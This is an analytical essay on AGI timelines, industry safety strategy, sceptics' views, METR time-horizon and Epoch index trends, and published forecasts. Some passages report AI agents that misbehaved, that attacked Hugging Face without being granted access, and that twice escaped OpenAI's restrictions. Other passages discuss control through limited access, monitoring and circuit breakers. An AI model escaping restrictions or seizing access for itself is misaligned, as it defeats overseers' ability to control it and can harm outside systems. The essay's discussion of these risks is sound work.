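Amodei justifies building dangerous technology by arguing that a careful company can improve the behaviour of the others, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can copy, and it competes for staff partly on its reputation for responsibility. When a candidate accepts a job because of some good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

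The autumn of 2026 provided a fair test of the idea. Soon after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, encouraged similar steps across the industry. The example spread quickly, but researchers quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* consider the access OpenAI has granted much narrower than what it promised.

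There is less evidence that restraint spreads between companies. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model, but it did so after its own agents misbehaved, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic influenced it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Publishing a safety method is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up months of its lead.

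Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead also accelerates the field. Zvi responds that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race on capabilities as well as on safety, which is a bad tradeoff if the industry's best safety practices are still far from adequate. He adds that Amodei concedes a company can have some of this influence from second place. The strategy therefore makes AI safer only if the standards it spreads reduce the danger by more than the extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect.

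### Companies judging their own safety

The people who say the risk is manageable also profit from taking it. Anthropic went public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested that claim.

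Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan for regulation would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. The second complaint is a little unfair, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

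The parts of a proposal that a company has worked out in detail can indicate whether it wants real constraints. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's governance plan specified preemption, which stops states from passing their own laws, far more fully than how to measure danger or who would measure it. By contrast, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with the law. These positions suggest that his company wants more than protection from its critics.

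They do not settle whether the rules would work. Zvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report so that a determined company would find it hard to game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept another that it treats as the real one.

### Who supports pacing and who rejects it

Sam Altman endorsed the September essay, saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). Alberto also names Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as supporters in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI has since argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from losing out to careless ones. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* presents this as a central purpose of OpenAI's proposal. Altman's support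 has limits, though, because he and Brockman still want many companies to compete.

Not everyone in the industry agrees. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam called Amodei's second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's extinction estimate, which suggests he would see little reason for the industry to slow down. Nvidia might also sell fewer chips if it did.

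President Trump refused outright. Alberto quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". China's reaction was also hostile, with the state-run *Global Times* describing the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing has some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants tighter controls to deny it advanced chips. He considers both necessary, arguing that American companies can risk slowing down only if China cannot use the time to overtake them.

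Legislation may have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration will veto whatever they pass, so they would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing, having "seen the consequences of their inaction".

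## The view that AGI is far off or will change the world slowly

Christiano and Amodei both expect AGI soon and differ mainly over whether people can make it safe. Other researchers doubt that it is close or that it would change the world quickly. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think today's methods will not produce AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the world will take decades to absorb it. LeCun also thinks that central control of AI is a bigger danger than AI escaping human control.

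A person can accept one of these claims without the others. LeCun could be wrong about today's methods, for example, while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption.

### Whether current methods can reach AGI

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He objects to the industry's reliance on large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that LLMs are useful and have a market but will not lead to human-level intelligence.

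LeCun says LLMs have done so well "because language is easy", Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. Text consists of a limited stock of symbols, so a model can estimate how likely each one is to come next, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a busy street. He therefore wants to build "world models", which would learn from video, sound and other noisy data to predict the likely results of an action. A system could use these predictions to plan before it acts, according to Brown University (2026). He called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human level "complete BS".

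He mostly cites things machines still cannot do. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he pointed to the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, and argued that no machine can do what a 10-year-old can.

In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that neural networks become unreliable when a problem differs from their training examples. He wanted developers to combine them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does. Models have improved so much since then that the title now looks wrong. His argument about methods is harder to judge, because today's agents write and run code to check their work, which is arguably a partial version of the combination he wanted.

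LeCun's argument is strongest against definitions of AGI that include physical work. It is much weaker on whether AI can automate AI research, because researchers do most of that work at a computer. It also concerns the route to AGI more than the date. If world models work as well as he hopes, AGI could arrive soon. LeCun also has money at stake, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models. Jensen Huang had a similar interest when he announced AGI, because he sells the chips that run it.

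### A prediction for 1 January 2030

In a forum post from the spring of 2025, a sceptic predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would not exist and would still not be imminent. The first piece of evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy but on which no model then scored above 5%. The sceptic took the low scores as a sign that models lacked the general intelligence to handle unfamiliar problems.

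One commenter replied that designers deliberately pick puzzles that current models fail, so a low score a few weeks after release means little. Later results support this. On ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2026, the best score rose from about 0.5% at launch to Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness six months later. The low scores of 2025 are no longer good evidence that AGI is far off. The prediction could still come true, and its author had always said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

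Several of the post's other reasons have weakened too. The author thought models were improving slowly. But according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the research group Epoch AI, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, believes a faster trend began in early 2024. The author also argued that the stock market did not expect AGI within five years. Share prices cannot settle that question, but Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public. The claim that AI could not yet replace translators was doubtful even in 2025. That April, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, listed translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs to AI.

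The reasons for this view that have held up best are that robots remain far behind chatbots and that AI's effect on most firms' productivity is still hard to see. Surveyed experts also still put AGI well after 2030. The claim that AGI needs fundamental discoveries remains untested, because nobody can be sure a discovery is missing until progress stops without it.

### Why adoption could take decades

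Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds even if models keep improving. They reject the label of AI sceptic and compare AI to electricity. When they call AI "normal", they mean that people and institutions will shape its effects, as they did with earlier powerful technologies. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the changes to happen "over a period of decades, not months or years".

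The two authors divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages:

1. Invention. Researchers develop a new method, such as the LLM.
2. Innovation. Companies turn the method into products.
3. Adoption. People and firms decide to use the products and learn how.
4. Diffusion. Organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of them.

A better model speeds up only some of the work of adopting AI. Electric power produced little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they then had to hire, train and manage workers differently.

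Learning on the job can be slow as well. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but this has taken more than two decades. Their mistakes can kill people, so companies could expand trials only gradually. In other industries, much of a firm's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so an AI system may have to learn similar work separately at each firm.

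This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests memorised law much more than the skills of a practising lawyer. Preparing a legal filing is harder to score because it has no single correct answer, but automating it would change the profession far more.

Some evidence suggests that technology is easier to predict than its consequences. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as "eerily accurate" about AI itself. The forecast's predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of the guide's authors.

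*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and the idea of strict speed limits. Unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI system might plan a factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. But it could not pass a law or make a patient's disease progress faster in a drug trial. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, and think the important question is then how to make trials faster. So the bottlenecks are not fixed, but removing them takes political and practical work.

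### What the adoption figures show

American firms are adopting AI steadily but slowly. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by about 2031. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so the date is only a rough guide. The share also counts a firm that uses a chatbot for its newsletter the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

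Large companies are moving faster, but there is little sign that gains in profit are spreading. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The history of electricity would lead us to expect this pattern, but we would also see it if the agents were not very useful.

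Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI early and a finished program costs almost nothing to distribute. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Someone still has to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade people to use it. This is the strongest adoption evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

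The evidence on jobs is more mixed. In an August 2026 study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes, such as a general fall in hiring, are hard to rule out. If AI is responsible, it has had a large effect on one group of workers within four years of ChatGPT's release. That would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect sectors to change at different speeds, but those workers would have been affected much sooner than "decades" suggests.

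AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. At that last rate, revenue quadruples in eight months. The share of US firms using AI grew by less than a quarter over eight months, so much of the new revenue probably comes from customers who already used AI and now use far more of it.

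Revenue is good evidence that businesses want AI, but weaker evidence that it has changed what they produce. Todd favors revenue as a hard-to-game measure, since companies would not keep paying more for something useless. But factory owners paid for electric motors long before they learned to profit from them. None of these figures can show how quickly firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job unaided, because no such system has been on sale.

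### When the danger arises inside an AI company

Slow adoption in the wider economy gives little reassurance about a danger that begins inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the attack didn't depend on other businesses adopting them first. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research almost immediately, which is all that Christiano's feedback loop requires. Salvaggio reports Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May, when only about a fifth of American firms used AI. Outsiders can't easily judge how much faster this makes the company, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful for estimating the speedup.

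This is a serious problem for the 2025 essay, which held that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it ran anything important. Gradual promotion of this kind limits the powers that people give a system, but does much less to limit powers it takes for itself. The July agents got access to Hugging Face without anyone trusting them with it.

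Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their safety argument does not depend on slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their example is fuzzers, programs that find faults in software by feeding it strange inputs. Fuzzers have for years been better than people at finding faults, and they are free to download, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

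They want governments to fund similar testing with AI for schools, hospitals and power grids, as part of what they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think restricting access to powerful models would gain at most a few months, because developers soon release comparable models that anyone can download. Even a few months could be valuable to a hospital that has not fixed its systems, though. They agree that restrictions might help in the short run, and they expect a difficult transition.

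They propose controlling AI that acts against its developer's wishes without relying on alignment. Developers would give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically if it crosses a safety limit. The 2025 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* claims that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI has since escaped OpenAI's restrictions twice, in July and September, which makes this claim look too optimistic, although monitoring quickly caught the second escape. Control may well be achievable, but OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in the field, has found it hard.

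The argument for control also depends partly on how persuasive AI becomes, since a system that could talk its overseers into anything would be hard to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because a donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted in their 2025 essay that people often give to charity voluntarily.

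Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how to treat the worst outcomes. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a lower priority. The asteroid is a slightly awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by urgently taking more measurements. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

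Their position on self-improving AI has changed in emphasis. In 2025 they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design could not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

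He is calm partly because of an experiment in Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which experts rejected both papers that AI agents wrote on unpublished research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If self-improvement could break the framework, evidence from inside AI companies matters more than the Census figures for judging whether the framework will hold.

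### Central control as the larger danger

LeCun fears that whoever controls AI will filter what people learn, which could happen without AGI or even much better models. According to TVW, some sceptics also worry that talk of an AI doomsday could lead to regulations that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than an AI takeover. They also think that if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single mistake could destroy an enormous amount of data, but that the company's dominance would be the bigger problem.

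The remedies conflict, as OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities showed. Releasing models freely would spread power more widely, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that a compromise probably would not work and instead recommends measures that help in either case, such as protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

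LeCun may be right that central control is a danger, but ranking it above an AI takeover requires some confidence that a takeover is unlikely. His confidence comes largely from his view that LLMs are a dead end, so someone who is unsure of that view has reason to worry about both dangers.

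## Whether current trends reach AGI by 2030

Forecasters guess when AGI might arrive by extending trends in how quickly models improve at particular kinds of work, because nobody can directly measure how far a model is from AGI. They rely most on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI agents can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining benchmarks.

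### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled human takes to finish it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks where it has no reliable times.
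2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The curve is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is:

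p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. p is 50% when t equals h, and 80% when t equals h / 4^(1/b). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon is about 12 hours at 50% but only 70 minutes at 80%, because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

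A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand hour-long maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

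### The trends up to late 2026

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists more recent values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
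|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

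Before 2024, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (a little over four months). The intervals for individual models are very wide because only five of the 228 tasks in this suite take a human 16 hours or more, and one METR researcher told people to take "extremely noisy" literally. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a changed set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the old intervals.

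On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new measurements from a suite with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend surprisingly well. Starting from 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time predicts about 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra.

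The ECI solves a different problem. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so no single test can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026. Epoch AI instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still share a scale if other models have scores on both sets of benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

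According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At 14 points a year, models would be as far above Astra by August 2029 as Astra is above GPT-4. That would be a very large improvement, but nobody knows which ECI score, if any, corresponds to AGI.

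Measured progress depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd counted 37 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index in spring 2026 and guessed that Anthropic's version, the AECI, contains more coding and agent tasks. Mythos was roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but on the AECI it represented six months of progress in two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025.

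Both series probably overstate progress across all cognitive work. The faster trend since 2024 began around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to learn to work through a problem before answering. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

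### Extending the trend to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours. The time until agents can complete a task of that length depends on how many times the horizon must double:

months needed = log2(2,000 / current horizon) × months per doubling

The horizon needs about 7.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or about 9.3 from the 3.1 hours that Mythos Preview reached at an 80% success rate when METR tested it in March. The last row below assumes that Astra's working week means 40 hours at a 50% success rate.

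| Starting point | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, March 2026 | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | Around the end of 2029 |

The projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Across the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, a four-month doubling time gives dates from October 2027 to December 2028. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by almost two years.

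The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant for years. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. This fit gives only limited support to the assumption, because a curve that will eventually level off also looks exponential in its early stages.

Todd says many people expect growth to speed up, because an agent that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers objected that junior programmers who handle multi-week tasks well can't necessarily run a project that lasts for years. In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that spending on reinforcement learning had started from almost nothing and could not keep growing so quickly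 once it took up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. 80,000 Hours says reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, yet METR's November figures show no slowdown. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still prove correct.

### Why a one-year horizon would not be AGI

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours would still fail half of the tasks that take people that long. METR points out that the people it times have little context for each task, like a new hire, so matching them is easier than matching an employee who knows the project well. Its tasks cover only a few fields, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

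Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require an agent to manage limited resources, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. I think this goes too far, because agents have also improved at real work, though from a much lower level.

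OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best evidence of this. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to those four figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's. But the October horizon is only just over a twentieth of a working week, and at that rate of doubling it wouldn't reach 2,000 hours until about the end of 2030.

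This is a very rough calculation from two points in time. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the figures understate the progress.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. It finds that the time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. The two readings are compatible, because agents may be getting much better at tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable at short ones. The 80% figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, though even 80% may be too low a standard.

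Judgement is another weakness. In one task in METR's November suite, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

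How much AI's weakness at this kind of work would delay AGI depends on whether it is behind by a fixed amount or improving more slowly. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and 80,000 Hours says the messier tasks in METR's suite have improved at a similar rate to the rest. If that holds generally, a 20-fold gap adds only about a year and a half at a four-month doubling time. If messy work improves at half the speed, the gap will keep widening and the dates in the table will be of little use for predicting AGI.

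### Why 2030 might be a turning point

Benchmark trends have continued because developers keep training models with more computing power and better algorithms. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Most of this growth comes from spending, which grew 2.5-fold a year, and the rest from better chips and from adapting them to AI. Better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as effective every year. Together, the growth in computing power and the better algorithms multiply "effective compute" by about 12 a year.

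Developers have found several ways to make AI models more capable. They train larger base models on text, use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, let them use more computation on each problem, and build software that lets them act as agents. Small gains in an agent's reliability can have large effects on tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

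80,000 Hours expects these methods to keep working until at least 2028. After that, several inputs may become much harder to increase:

- **Money.** Big technology companies can already afford to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's computing power. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which they could pay only if AI earned revenue on that scale.
- **Chips.** AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. Once AI has taken most of the rest, growth depends on new factories and on lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML.
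- **Power.** AI chips may use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so a tenfold increase would require 40% or more.
- **Researchers.** Discoveries get harder to make, so steady progress needs ever more people. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and no field can grow like that for long.

Chip production may be the tightest limit. From 2029, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production. With chips improving by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by about 50% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly six years, compared with less than two when computing power grows fourfold a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in the number of researchers also slowed, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

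This is why some forecasters treat 2030 as a turning point. If AGI requires some unknown amount of effective compute and research, developers are most likely to reach it while both are growing fastest. If they haven't reached it by about 2030, the chance of reaching it in any given year would then fall. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes the same argument and suggests that a trillion-dollar computing cluster is close to the most the US economy could support.

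The argument doesn't show that AGI will come before the slowdown, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. The slowdown could also come later than expected. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price for it. TSMC has spent about $150 billion on plant and equipment in five years, and AI companies could finance far more if their revenue reached trillions of dollars. AI systems could also do enough of the research to make up for the shortage of researchers. But a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could make the slowdown come sooner.

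Revenue is one check on whether investment can continue. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion a year, and this revenue has more than tripled each year. Four more years of such growth would bring it to about $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of today's world economy. 80,000 Hours thinks a system earning that much would be close to AGI. But this argument is partly circular, since revenue could keep growing that fast only if AI learned to do most of the work it cannot do now.

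### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different things. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, summarises the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which forecast an AI that does software development almost by itself in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. In February 2026 the group expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By November, thezvi disagreed with the group in *Quickly, There's No Time* because he thought AI able to fully automate AI research had slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

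| Forecaster | What must exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | More likely than not in 2027, on thezvi's account |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | About 40% within the next few years and a further 30% by 2036 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a set of mostly language and reasoning tests | August 2028 |
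| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

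Forecasts depend on how AGI is defined. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, much the same crowd gives dates four years apart for two AGI questions. One difference is that the question with the later date requires a robot. The median of 2050 in the last row is conditional on AGI existing before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave that condition an 80% chance, so the median implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

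Almost everyone now expects AGI sooner than they used to. According to BlueDot Impact, the AI Impacts survey's estimate moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later, and the Metaculus estimate moved earlier by more than two decades after 2022. Even Yann LeCun, who thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI, said in 2025 that it might be "several years" away, according to 80,000 Hours.

Within about a year, the AI Futures Project delayed its forecast dates by roughly four years, after adding limits on power, data centres and chips to its model, then brought them forward again as evidence of faster progress came in. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a date that moves by several years in twelve months is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right.

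### How past forecasts scored

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

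Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. By September 2026 AI had scored 94%. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although mathematicians have not formally validated the proof.

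Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that the faster trend after 2024 would partly revert to the old one, but it didn't. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and another doubling may take a model from 10% to 20% rather than 12%.

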